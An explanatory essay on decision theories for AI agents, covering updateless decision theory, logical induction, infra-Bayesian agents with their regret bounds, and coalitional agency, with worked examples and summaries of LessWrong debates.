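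Giving an action a very small probability can still mislead an agent. Suppose the agent on the island is almost certain that it will stay. It gives a probability of one in a million to jumping on purpose and swimming, and nine in a million to jumping because of a hardware fault and sinking. Conditional on jumping, the chance of a fault is 90%, so jumping is worth only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for staying. The agent stays, and each day it stays, it becomes more confident that it will never jump on purpose. Wyeth lists as an open problem how his agent behaves when its action probabilities approach zero.

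## Choosing the prior for an agent that does not update

An agent that updates on its observations may overcome a bad prior, but a UDT agent always ranks policies using its original prior, so a mistake in that prior can affect everything it does. In 2025 Wyeth argued that this creates a conflict between two Bayesian ideals, consistency and learning.

Consistency, even over time, doesn't make a prior accurate. In Wyeth's view, a prior that captures nothing about reality is a set of mistaken beliefs, and an agent that acts on bad enough beliefs may never find out that they are wrong. Evidence tends to bring reasonable priors into agreement, but that helps only if the evidence also changes the probabilities people act on. UDT requires even more consistency, because the agent must always do what its earlier self would have committed it to do.

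The risk depends on how early a prior the agent uses. In the most demanding version of UDT, the agent honours commitments it would have made before it existed, since someone may have examined its code when deciding whether to build it. It must then choose a policy knowing nothing about the universe except what pure reason can establish, and Wyeth isn't sure that any ordinary prior is safe for this. A milder version uses a prior from soon after the agent's creation, when it knows some basic facts. Dai's UDT adds a risk to either version because it also holds the agent's mathematical beliefs fixed, so an early mathematical error could make the agent follow a stupid strategy forever.

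The argument doesn't apply to a UDT agent with an accurate prior, which is what Demski assumes when he requires decision problems to be calibrated. It also doesn't show that UDT agents can't learn, since a policy can respond to evidence, as Dai's did with the balls from the urn. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), writing that for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the prior then determines which information may influence the agent, and that this will vary from one prior to another.

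Wyeth's alternative is an EDT agent that chooses policies for its future using everything it currently knows. LessWrong users call this "Son of EDT", after the agent that an EDT agent would turn itself into. It could still go wrong if it could rewrite itself from its first moment, when it knows almost nothing. Wyeth blames this more on the danger of letting a new agent modify itself than on EDT. Later rewrites can at least use the mathematics the agent has learned by then.

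### Rewards from Lizard World

Demski gives an example of a prior that interferes with learning in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose the prior gives some probability to the agent's ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would. On Earth, the agent faces a counterfactual mugging in which paying is worth $4,950 ex ante. If Lizard World has a probability of 1%, refusing is the better policy when

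0.01 × reward > 0.99 × 4,950

so a reward above $490,050 is enough. The agent then refuses to pay on Earth, however sure it is that it isn't in Lizard World.

A dogmatic prior can also trap an agent that updates, but a single departure from its policy would show that agent that the threat was empty. An experiment could not help an agent that does not update, because it can already see that it is on Earth and still ranks its policies as if it couldn't. Other imaginary worlds might punish the same behaviour and cancel out the lizards' reward, but there is no reason to expect a broad prior to balance in this way. Demski concludes that UDT handles counterfactual mugging only on the unstated assumption that the agent has learned that it faces one and that nothing else in its prior interferes.

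### A bet on a digit of pi

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, such as the value of a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. The standard axioms of probability rule it out, because they give every logical truth a probability of 1 and require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A entails B. The definition of pi entails every digit, so anyone certain of the definition must be certain of all the digits. Someone who thinks a distant digit is 50% likely to be even is therefore incoherent, and a bookie who had calculated the digit could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The axioms also imply that even calculation that uses no resources has no value, because a coherent agent is already certain of the result.

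The *counterlogical mugging* uses such a digit in place of the coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even, and pays out $10,000 on the same terms as before if it is odd. The agent can't check the digit. If the agent initially considers even and odd equally likely, paying is again worth $4,950 ex ante, but it is less clear what those probabilities mean, because the digit, unlike the result of a coin flip, is the same in every possible world. If the digit is even, someone who knew all of mathematics would say that paying was always going to lose $100.

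One can reply that the ex ante view describes only what the agent knew, not what could have happened. The predictor's rule works whether the digit is even or odd, because when the digit is odd, the predictor can simulate the agent being told falsely that it is even. If the predictor uses a new distant digit each time, and those digits are split between even and odd as evenly as the known ones, an agent that always pays will average about $4,950 per encounter.

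That defence treats the digit as one of a series that looks random to the agent. It is much less convincing for the second decimal digit of pi, which is 4. Yet a UDT agent whose prior dates from before it learned arithmetic would pay $100 in that case too, because it did not know the digit then.

### A market in mathematical statements

To avoid such mistakes, an agent needs sensible probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. *Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, produces them as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3. Each day a theorem prover adds to its list of results and the algorithm sets new prices. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time and buy or sell according to the prices.

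A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed sum. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader can exploit the market. Suppose the price of a conjecture kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore converge.

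Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets it. The algorithm considers more and more traders, caps what each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined orders could earn almost nothing however the statements turned out. Such prices exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. In the limit, the following results hold:

- The prices converge to coherent probabilities, with 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one.
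- If a fast program can list a series of theorems, later theorems in the series have prices close to 1 as soon as the program lists them, even if their proofs take far longer to find.
- If half the statements in a series are true and no trader can find a pattern in them, their prices approach one half.

The last result covers distant digits of pi if their pattern of odd and even is as hard to predict as it seems. But all three results concern the long run. The criterion would still hold if someone replaced the first million days' prices with nonsense, because no trader could make an unlimited profit in that time. The algorithm is also much too slow to use.

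This is a serious problem for UDT because an agent that never updates needs one fixed set of probabilities. Its designer would have to pick a day and use that day's prices as its probabilities forever, but the criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day.

If the designer picks an early day, the agent may be unable to use its own calculations. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another contains a debt of $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. If the prior links the result to the contents, the best policy is to do the calculation and open the envelope with the $100. But if the early prices treat the result and the contents as unrelated, opening either envelope has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −$4,950 under the prior, whatever the calculation shows, so the agent will leave both shut.

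A late day has the opposite drawback, because the prior can already contain the fact that the policy was supposed to ignore. In the counterlogical mugging, paying is the better policy only while the probability that the digit is even is below 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. After the theorem prover reaches the digit, the price passes that threshold, and an agent with those prices refuses to pay. For a very distant digit, the prices may reflect sound arithmetic for a long time while still giving a 50% chance that the digit is even. But no single day is right for every fact, because an agent may calculate some digits before it learns much more basic truths.

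### Updating on some facts and not others

In the discussion of Soto's essay, one reader instead proposes an agent that updates on its calculations but not on its observations. It would pay when the mugging depends on a coin and refuse when it depends on a digit of pi. The reader accepts that this agent would lose out in counterlogical muggings, but thinks the loss is worthwhile because the agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking.

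Soto, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, objects that no sharp line separates calculation from observation. Reading a pocket calculator's display, for instance, is an observation that reveals a mathematical fact. He is more worried that other agents may exploit an agent that responds to what it works out. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver will swerve once he works out that the other never will, the other has a reason to commit first to driving straight. The agent could try to choose which calculations to respond to, but it would have to choose either before thinking about them, without knowing their results, or afterwards, when they had already influenced it.

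Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose that an agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. In their version of Chicken, Alice faces a predictor who moves first and foresees her policy. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if only she swerves, and nothing if only the predictor swerves. She plans never to swerve, expecting the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the predictor drive straight, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve.

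A closed-minded agent would keep to the plan of never swerving. Alice instead asks what prior she should have had if she had thought of crazy predictors at the start. If c is the probability she should have given them, never swerving is worth −10c, and swerving when the predictor doesn't is worth −1, so she should change her plan if c is above 0.1. She is still updateless in one respect, because she doesn't use the predictor's move as evidence that this predictor is crazy.

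An ordinary predictor can take advantage of this by deliberately driving straight, so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She then loses 1 when she could have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that keeps its old plan whenever changing it would allow such exploitation, but that agent crashes if the predictor really is crazy. They show that no rule can always both avoid exploitation and choose the policy that is best under the revised prior. They prefer to accept some exploitation, and they leave open how an agent should choose its new prior.

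### Learning with a delay

Alice changes her prior only when she thinks of something new. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* defines the broader idea as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. Demski proposes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that the agent eventually update on everything. At time t, the agent follows UDT with the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time f(t) if it had been updating all along. The delay can be long, but f(t) must increase without limit as t does.

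Suppose the predictor tosses a coin once, it lands tails, and the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have received $10,000 for every week in which it would have paid on tails. Ordinary UDT pays forever, because its prior still gives the coin even odds. Suppose instead that the agent in week t uses its beliefs from the end of week t/10, rounded down. It stops paying in week 10, when the beliefs it uses first include the toss. If the predictor tosses a new coin every week, this agent keeps paying, because the beliefs it uses never include the latest toss. They do eventually include plenty of evidence about how the predictor behaves.

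The main objection, which Demski attributes to an imaginary critic, is that an agent does worse by updating, as judged by its original prior, and so has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop updating. It could instead keep UDT and choose a prior in which other possible worlds have only a limited influence on each decision, but then it needs a reason to think that reality is like that. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior may not be a good reason. People aren't sure what their own prior is, or what it should be, so they wouldn't want a machine to treat its first estimate of their prior as final. In 2024 he noted that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would leave themselves unmodified. He and colleagues have since sketched some such theorems, but these require strong assumptions such as fairness.

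He argues that people who apply UDT to a problem usually assume the agent has learned what the problem is, which UDT alone doesn't ensure. He doesn't insist that rational agents must learn eventually. It is still an open question whether some broad prior would let an ordinary UDT agent learn and still pay when the predictor uses fresh coins.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) offers a more definite rule. His example is an AI system that has to learn whether people value puppies or rainbows. The two hypotheses are equally likely, and the system will soon find out which is true. It can make puppies worth 90 if people value them, or rainbows worth 100 if people value those. The policies compare as follows:

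| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, UDT does what people want. In the second, it always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies. Demski calls the hypotheses in the second case *nosy neighbours*. A hypothesis can be nosy if it assigns value to what happens in simulations or in mathematical descriptions of other worlds.

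Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the system does what an updateful agent would, which here means making whatever people turn out to value. It departs from this baseline only to follow the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains. In the example, any gain for one hypothesis is a loss for the other, so the system stays at the baseline and learns what people value.

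Trade is possible if the worlds suit different products. Suppose the world where people value puppies could produce either 90 puppies or 300 rainbows, and the other world either 120 puppies or 200 rainbows, with each item worth 1 to the hypothesis that values it:

| Policy | Puppy hypothesis | Rainbow hypothesis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 200 | 145 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 0 | 500 | 250 |
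| Swap products | 120 | 300 | 210 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 210 | 0 | 105 |

UDT makes rainbows in both worlds. Geometric UDT chooses the swap, with gains of 30 and 100. By Wald's theorem, some prior makes this policy optimal. Here, any prior that gives the puppy hypothesis between about 63% and 77% does so, though the agent actually assigns it 50%. Geometric UDT thus replaces the agent's actual prior with one whose optimal policy does at least as well under each hypothesis as an updateful agent would.

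As one commenter noticed, the rule has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis below the baseline. Otherwise making nothing would win, because −90 × −200 = 18,000, while the swap scores only 3,000. Demski points out a harder problem, which arises when one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues. They can't both gain, so the product is never positive, even for a policy that benefits every other hypothesis. If the set of hypotheses is so broad that every one has an opposite, no policy improves on the baseline for all of them. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition large enough that it almost certainly includes human values.

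Another commenter thinks UDT was right to make only rainbows in the first example, because if people don't mind which world the value is in, they should choose the product that takes fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the 50% describes what people care about. If it describes their uncertainty about what they truly value, he prefers a policy that protects those values, whichever they are, over one that has a higher average but might ignore them completely.

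### The price of a rare change of mind

Ordinary Bayesians also sometimes want to abandon a prior. Someone initially certain that a coin is fair must still give even odds after conditioning on a hundred heads in a row. Someone initially unsure of the coin's bias will come to expect heads in that case, but will conclude from a perfect alternation of heads and tails that the coin is fair. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, studies an agent that normally conditions but occasionally replaces its model. Any replacement exposes the agent to a Dutch book, and he calculates how large the loss can be.

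Let α be the initial probability the agent gives to ever replacing its model, and let B be the most it can lose on bets it makes afterwards. The bets it accepts before any replacement have an expected value of at least zero under its initial beliefs. It makes the later bets only if a replacement happens, so they lower the expected total by at most αB. A sure loss can't be greater than the expected loss, so no Dutch book can guarantee a loss of more than αB. If the agent gives a 5% chance to replacing its model and can lose at most $100 on later bets, its guaranteed loss is at most $5.

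The limit holds even if the initial model is badly wrong, because α is the agent's own probability. But the agent can't keep α small if it changes its model whenever something unlikely happens. Every particular sequence of a hundred tosses is extremely unlikely, so such an agent would always change its model. Weinstein has the agent specify in advance which patterns would make it give up its model, while it still considers them improbable.

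A new model can cause problems other than sure losses. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that one existing method of adding hypotheses partway through loses the usual Bayesian guarantee of converging on the truth, but they offer a revised method that keeps a version of it.

Weinstein's result also doesn't cover a predictor who responds to the agent's policy. Suppose the coin in the counterfactual mugging lands tails only 1% of the time, and the agent follows UDT except that it refuses to pay after tails. It then changes its mind with probability 1%, with $100 at stake, so αB is $1. But the predictor foresees the refusal and withholds the $10,000 after heads. Before the toss, the expected cost of the change of mind is 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $100 = $9,899.

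## Theories of agency without a single prior

A prior has to give a definite probability to everything that matters to the agent, even where the agent has no basis for choosing one. The open-minded and geometric versions of UDT change how an agent uses or revises its prior, but they still start with one. Some theories drop the single prior, while others drop the rule of maximising expected utility.

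### The best worst case

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020. In its simplest form, the agent's beliefs are a *credal set* C, a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. The agent chooses the policy π that achieves

max_π min_{μ ∈ C} E_μ[U | π]

Suppose the greenhouse owner knows only that the probability of frost tonight is between 0.05 and 0.25. Heating costs $20, and leaving the heater off has an expected cost between $5 and $25. If the owner compares worst cases, they should heat, because $20 is less than $25. A Bayesian who spread their credence evenly over that range would expect to lose $15 with the heater off, so they would leave it off.

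*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates the rule with the *Ellsberg paradox*. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red as highly as one on black from the same urn, but they value both bets less for the second urn. If utility is money, no prior can explain this, because the bets on red and black from either urn must be worth $100 together, and so $50 each if they are valued equally. A credal set can explain it if, for example, it allows any probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7 in the second urn. Each bet on that urn is then worth $30, while each bet on the first is worth $50. Tossing a coin to choose the colour raises the second urn's worst case to $50, so an infra-Bayesian agent can gain by randomising even when nothing is predicting it.

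Infra-Bayesianism is mainly meant to deal with the grain of truth problem. Diffractor (Appel's username) and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, present it as a solution to that problem and as a natural route to implementing UDT. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian one can describe part of the world and allow any behaviour from the rest. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements fairly well, while a set of distributions covers the people around it, who may react to it in ways it can't foresee. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the people are more complicated than the robot.

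### Keeping track of what did not happen

Agents with sets of probabilities can stop preferring their original plan after they update. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, an agent has to predict Y after observing X. It plans to predict 1 whatever X is, but once it has seen X, it prefers to toss a coin.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this change of mind by attaching a number b, the *offset*, to every distribution μ in the set. The offset starts at zero. In the version that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, put into code, an observation changes each pair as follows:

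(μ, b) → (L · μ, b + E_μ[(1 − L) · g])

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and g is the total reward of a history. The agent keeps the part of μ that fits what it saw, without yet rescaling it, and adds the expected reward from the rest to the offset. It then values an option by its worst case over all the pairs, including the offset. Finally, the agent rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is still worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is still worth 1, which doesn't change the order of the options.

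Suppose that a correct prediction earns 1, that the agent has seen X = 0, and that its policy was to predict 1 if it saw X = 1.

| After seeing X = 0 | Worst case if the agent forgets about X = 1 | Worst case with the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Predict 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/3 |

If the agent predicts 1, the chance of being right after X = 0 and the offset from X = 1 add up to the total probability that Y is 1, which is 2/3 under every distribution in the set. A distribution that lowers the chance of being right after X = 0 must therefore raise it after X = 1. The offset includes that gain, so the agent sticks to its plan.

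If the set contains only one distribution, the offset is usually the same for every option and drops out, which leaves ordinary Bayesian conditioning. But the offset matters when the agent's choice affects its reward in outcomes it has already ruled out. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails still counts the expected $5,000 from heads in the offset for paying, so it pays. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore a policy theory. The agent can reconsider at every step, but because it counts the offset, it follows the plan it made in advance.

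### Newcomb's problem without a policy-reading environment

One way to represent a predictor is to let the credal set depend on the policy. Aryal and colleagues do this for a small Newcomb problem in which the opaque box may hold $10 and the transparent one holds $1. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The policy is then worth

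10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + 1 − p

This rises with p whenever α exceeds 0.55, so the infra-Bayesian agent takes one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. The agent is told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which leaves it nothing to be pessimistic about. Any agent that ranked policies by this formula would make the same choices, whether or not it used infra-Bayesianism.

Another method, the *Nirvana trick*, relies on pessimism and needs only ordinary environments that can't read the policy. Each environment contains a fixed prediction, and if the agent ever proves the prediction wrong, its reward is infinite. With the usual sums and a perfect predictor, Newcomb's problem becomes:

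| Policy | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that plans for the worst case ignores any environment in which it would falsify the prediction, so it acts as if the predictor were always right. EDT acts the same way here if it assigns zero probability to wrong predictions, but the two differ in counterfactual mugging, where EDT refuses to pay.

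Transparent Newcomb is harder. If the environment predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one full, it leaves that box empty, and the agent never gets to prove the prediction wrong. The worst case is then $1,000 whatever the agent would do with a full box, so the agent is indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing, even though only one-boxing could win $1 million. The trick works again if the large box has a small chance of being full despite the prediction. Taking only the large box would then sometimes falsify the prediction, and the infinite reward for doing so would remove that environment from the worst case.

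### How fast these agents learn

Most of the recent theory concerns *regret*. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action, an adversary picks any distribution over outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, and the agent sees the outcome and collects a reward. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, and the adversary can react to everything that has happened so far. If V* is the highest expected reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee, then

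Regret = T · V* − E[total reward]

Kosoy proved in 2024 that, for a large class of hypotheses with a linear structure, an algorithm can keep regret growing only about as fast as √T, where T is the number of rounds. If regret is 10√T, the average shortfall per round is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is steady, but the split between them depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The algorithm can learn the total without learning to predict the split.

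Appel and Kosoy improved the bound so that it grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis. They also obtained √T regret for repeated episodes in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. Their forecasting method imitates a prediction market, much as logical induction does. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and an extra, pessimistic bettor makes money whenever the market forecasts more reward than the agent receives. The prices keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can profit forever. The market therefore can't keep making forecasts that conflict with a true hypothesis or overestimate the reward.

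Appel and Kosoy's algorithms take too long to run in practice. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case that can be solved in polynomial time, again with regret of about √T. The possible actions and outcomes each form a ball, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome. A simpler version of the learner repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It represents the average outcomes it considers possible by an ellipsoid, which starts small and grows only when a new average falls outside it. For each block, it picks the action with the best worst case within the ellipsoid. Because the ellipsoid starts small, these worst cases are too optimistic at first, so the learner tries actions it knows little about. Over a million rounds, the simpler version's regret is on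 the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the full algorithm.

No algorithm can beat √T here by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a related prediction problem in which a hypothesis may allow several answers. It proves that the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds is roughly constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. All the regret results assume that no mistake permanently lowers what the agent can guarantee later, so they don't cover an agent that might drown on its first attempt to swim.

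### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

An agent that always prepares for the worst might seem bound to waste its opportunities. Aryal and colleagues measured this cost in a choice between two arms of a slot machine, which pay 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The agent doesn't know which arm is which. In a safe world that is the whole story, but in a risky world the better-paying arm sometimes costs 1,000. They compared a Bayesian agent with an infra-Bayesian one that had no probability for being in a risky world:

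| Actual share of risky worlds | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Bayesian's median regret | Infra-Bayesian's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Regret here is measured against an agent that knows the true world. Pessimism greatly reduced regret when the agent would otherwise have had a terrible prior, but increased it substantially when the prior would have been right.

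The regret theorems offer a partial defence. More than one hypothesis can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis. Suppose the agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who shows heads 90% of the time. The hypothesis "the opponent may do anything" is true and guarantees winning half the rounds. "The opponent shows heads at least 80% of the time" is also true and guarantees 80%. If the agent's class includes both, it will learn to win at least about 80% of the time. It is not guaranteed to reach 90%, and without the second hypothesis it would not be guaranteed more than 50%.

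The slot-machine agent had no such protection because its designers put the safe and risky worlds into one set and had it choose greedily. If they had treated the two worlds as rival hypotheses, a low-regret learner would have had to try the better-paying arm to find out whether it was safe, and would sometimes have lost 1,000. The agent's caution therefore depends on which worlds the designer puts in a single hypothesis. Kosoy describes the adversary as a mathematical way to represent aversion to unquantifiable uncertainty, so the agent doesn't have to believe that a real adversary exists. But the designer still has to decide which uncertainties belong in the set, and someone who worried about arbitrary priors may worry about arbitrary sets too.

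Aryal and colleagues' other experiment shows that infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents can make the same choice. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the second arm, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents that did worse were certain that each arm's probability was at a particular endpoint of its range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm.

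### Judging hypotheses by their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do without coherent beliefs. They object that standard theories assume *logical omniscience*, the ability to work out every logical and mathematical truth, and that this leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent. Games are a common example, since each player tries to predict the others.

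Their criterion concerns how an agent learns over an endless series of decisions. Roughly, a rational agent must

- test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often;
- follow the hypotheses that keep their promises of high reward.

Suppose the agent can pay 45 cents in every round for a ticket that returns $1 if some distant digit of pi is even. One hypothesis recommends always buying and predicts an average gain of 5 cents. Another recommends buying only when a quick test indicates an even digit, and predicts a gain of 55 cents on each of those tickets. If the test is useless, those tickets gain about 5 cents on average, so the agent stops relying on the second hypothesis. The agent has to keep retrying hypotheses it has rejected, but it can do so less and less often. Retrying one only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on takes up 1% of the first 10,000 rounds and 0.1% of the first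 million.

The agent doesn't need a probability for any digit or a theory of causes. In a repeated Newcomb problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, a hypothesis that recommends taking one box and estimates a reward of $990,000 is right on average. If a hypothesis recommends taking both boxes and estimates $1,001,000, the agent gets only $11,000 on average when it tests that hypothesis, provided that the predictor foresees the tests too, so the agent learns to take one box.

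This theory is unusual, but it is still an action theory because the agent learns how well particular choices turn out. If the boxes are transparent, a hypothesis that recommends taking both when the large box is full correctly predicts a payoff of $1,001,000 every time the agent sees a full box, and the rough criterion doesn't penalize it for the full boxes the agent doesn't see.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies that such agents can converge to when they play against each other. In game theory, folk theorems typically show that repeated play can sustain a wide range of outcomes, often including cooperation. The criterion is less helpful to an agent that can't repeat its choices. It requires the agent to test everything infinitely often, which is dangerous if one of the tests is fatal. As with logical induction, an agent can also meet the criterion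 in the long run and still choose badly on any particular day.

### Giving up independence

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument for expected utility relies on the *independence axiom*. It says that if an agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A. Infra-Bayesian agents violate this axiom, which resembles Savage's sure-thing principle. The bets on red and black from the unknown urn were worth $30 each, so by independence a coin toss between them should also have been worth $30, but it was worth $50.

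LessWrong users debated in 2026 whether rationality requires following the independence axiom. The case against this requirement begins with a distinction between three questions: how good a given gamble is, which gamble an option amounts to, and how choices at different times should fit together. CDT, EDT and FDT differ on the second question, but all normally use expected utility to answer the first. The independence axiom concerns only the first question, so a causal or functional decision theorist could reject it without changing their view of decision problems that involve predictors.

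The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* is one such alternative. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise, its value is r(p) · x, where r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose that utility is money and r(p) = p/(2 − p), which gives less weight than p to any uncertain gain. In the second version of Allais's problem, a 34% chance of $2,400 competes with a 33% chance of $2,500:

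34% chance of $2,400: 0.2048 × 2,400 = 491.6

33% chance of $2,500: 0.1976 × 2,500 = 494.0

Before the draw, the agent prefers the $2,500 gamble. If it then learns that its ticket is 34 or lower, the choice is between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. The gamble is now worth only 0.943 × 2,500 = 2,357 to the agent, so it prefers the $2,400.

Defenders of independence reply that anyone can exploit such an agent. If it holds the $2,400 option, it will pay $1 before the draw to switch to the $2,500 gamble. If its ticket is 34 or lower, it will pay another $1 to switch back, which leaves it $2 poorer than if it had never switched. If the ticket is above 34, it wins nothing and is $1 poorer. The agent considered each trade an improvement when it made it.

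The exploit works only on a naive chooser. A sophisticated chooser foresees the second switch and doesn't pay for the first, though it then gives up the gamble it liked best. A resolute chooser pays $1, keeps the gamble and refuses to switch back. An agent that violates independence can therefore avoid exploitation, but only by giving up its preferred gamble or by sticking to a plan it would later prefer to abandon. An agent that must evaluate each new situation afresh and also never depart from an earlier plan will find it hard to avoid maximizing expected utility. Buchak's formula can apply to single actions, but to carry out its preferred plan and stay safe from such trades, the agent has to use the formula to choose a policy and then stick to that policy.

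### An agent as a coalition

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a theory that applies at every scale, from the parts of a mind to a whole person or an organisation. In 2025 he outlined one called *coalitional agency*, in which an agent is a group of cooperating subagents with their own goals. He presented it as a rough sketch with some half-formed ideas. An earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, considers whether the goals of AI systems will become more systematic as the systems grow more intelligent, until they pursue something simple and pointless. It suggests that an AI might prevent this itself, because most agents have reason to preserve their existing goals.

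A coalition need not act like an expected utility maximiser. Suppose option A is worth 10 to one subagent and nothing to the other, and option B does the reverse. The sum of their expected utilities is 10 for A, for B and for a fair coin toss between them. If the subagents instead bargain by maximising the product of their expected gains, like the hypotheses in Demski's Geometric UDT, A and B both score 0 and the coin toss scores 5 × 5 = 25. The coalition then strictly prefers a toss between two options that it considers equally good, which violates independence. It also has to be resolute and accept the result of the toss, because if it bargained afresh after the coin picked A, another toss would again score 25 and it would keep tossing forever.

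Critics worry that coalitions are unstable because the subagents could choose a leader at random and let it decide everything. The group would then maximise the leader's expected utility like any ordinary agent. If choosing a leader at random is worth 5 to each of two subagents, both prefer a compromise that gives them 7 each. The worry is more serious if the best compromise gives them only 4 each, because both would then prefer a random leader.

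Coalitional agency is about what agents consist of, so it is closest to the design level. It might also help with evaluating actions an agent won't take, if a different subagent evaluated each option and the theory explained how the subagents should reason about one another. Ngo's outline doesn't yet include that explanation or a definite bargaining rule, so it makes few predictions about what a coalition would choose.

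### One theory of bounded agents or many

Researchers in the community that grew up around MIRI often say that "we are confused about agency". In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Wyeth objects that this ignores a large body of work in statistics, economics, game theory and computer science, and he is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word. He compares agency to biological life. Evolution is a general principle, living things share mechanisms such as DNA, and thermodynamics limits them, but they work in many different ways. On this view, people may be confused about particular topics, such as what it means for one system to let another correct it reliably, without being confused about agency as a whole. He makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who he thinks are tackling the general problem directly and should continue.

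One commenter replied that the phrase means expected utility theory has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better theory remains to be found, and that researchers should treat the clearest anomalies as clues. The commenter noted that physicists before Einstein could have pointed to many successful equations involving space and time and concluded that nobody was confused about either.

Wyeth answered that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents and that he sees no reason to expect an elegant general theory for bounded ones. He suggested that different theories may suit different aspects of agency. Another commenter argued that flaws in one theory usually point to a better one, and that a theory of bounded agents should become the theory of unbounded agents as the bounds are relaxed. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory of bounded agents would have to do this, but pointed out that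 this doesn't mean one exists.

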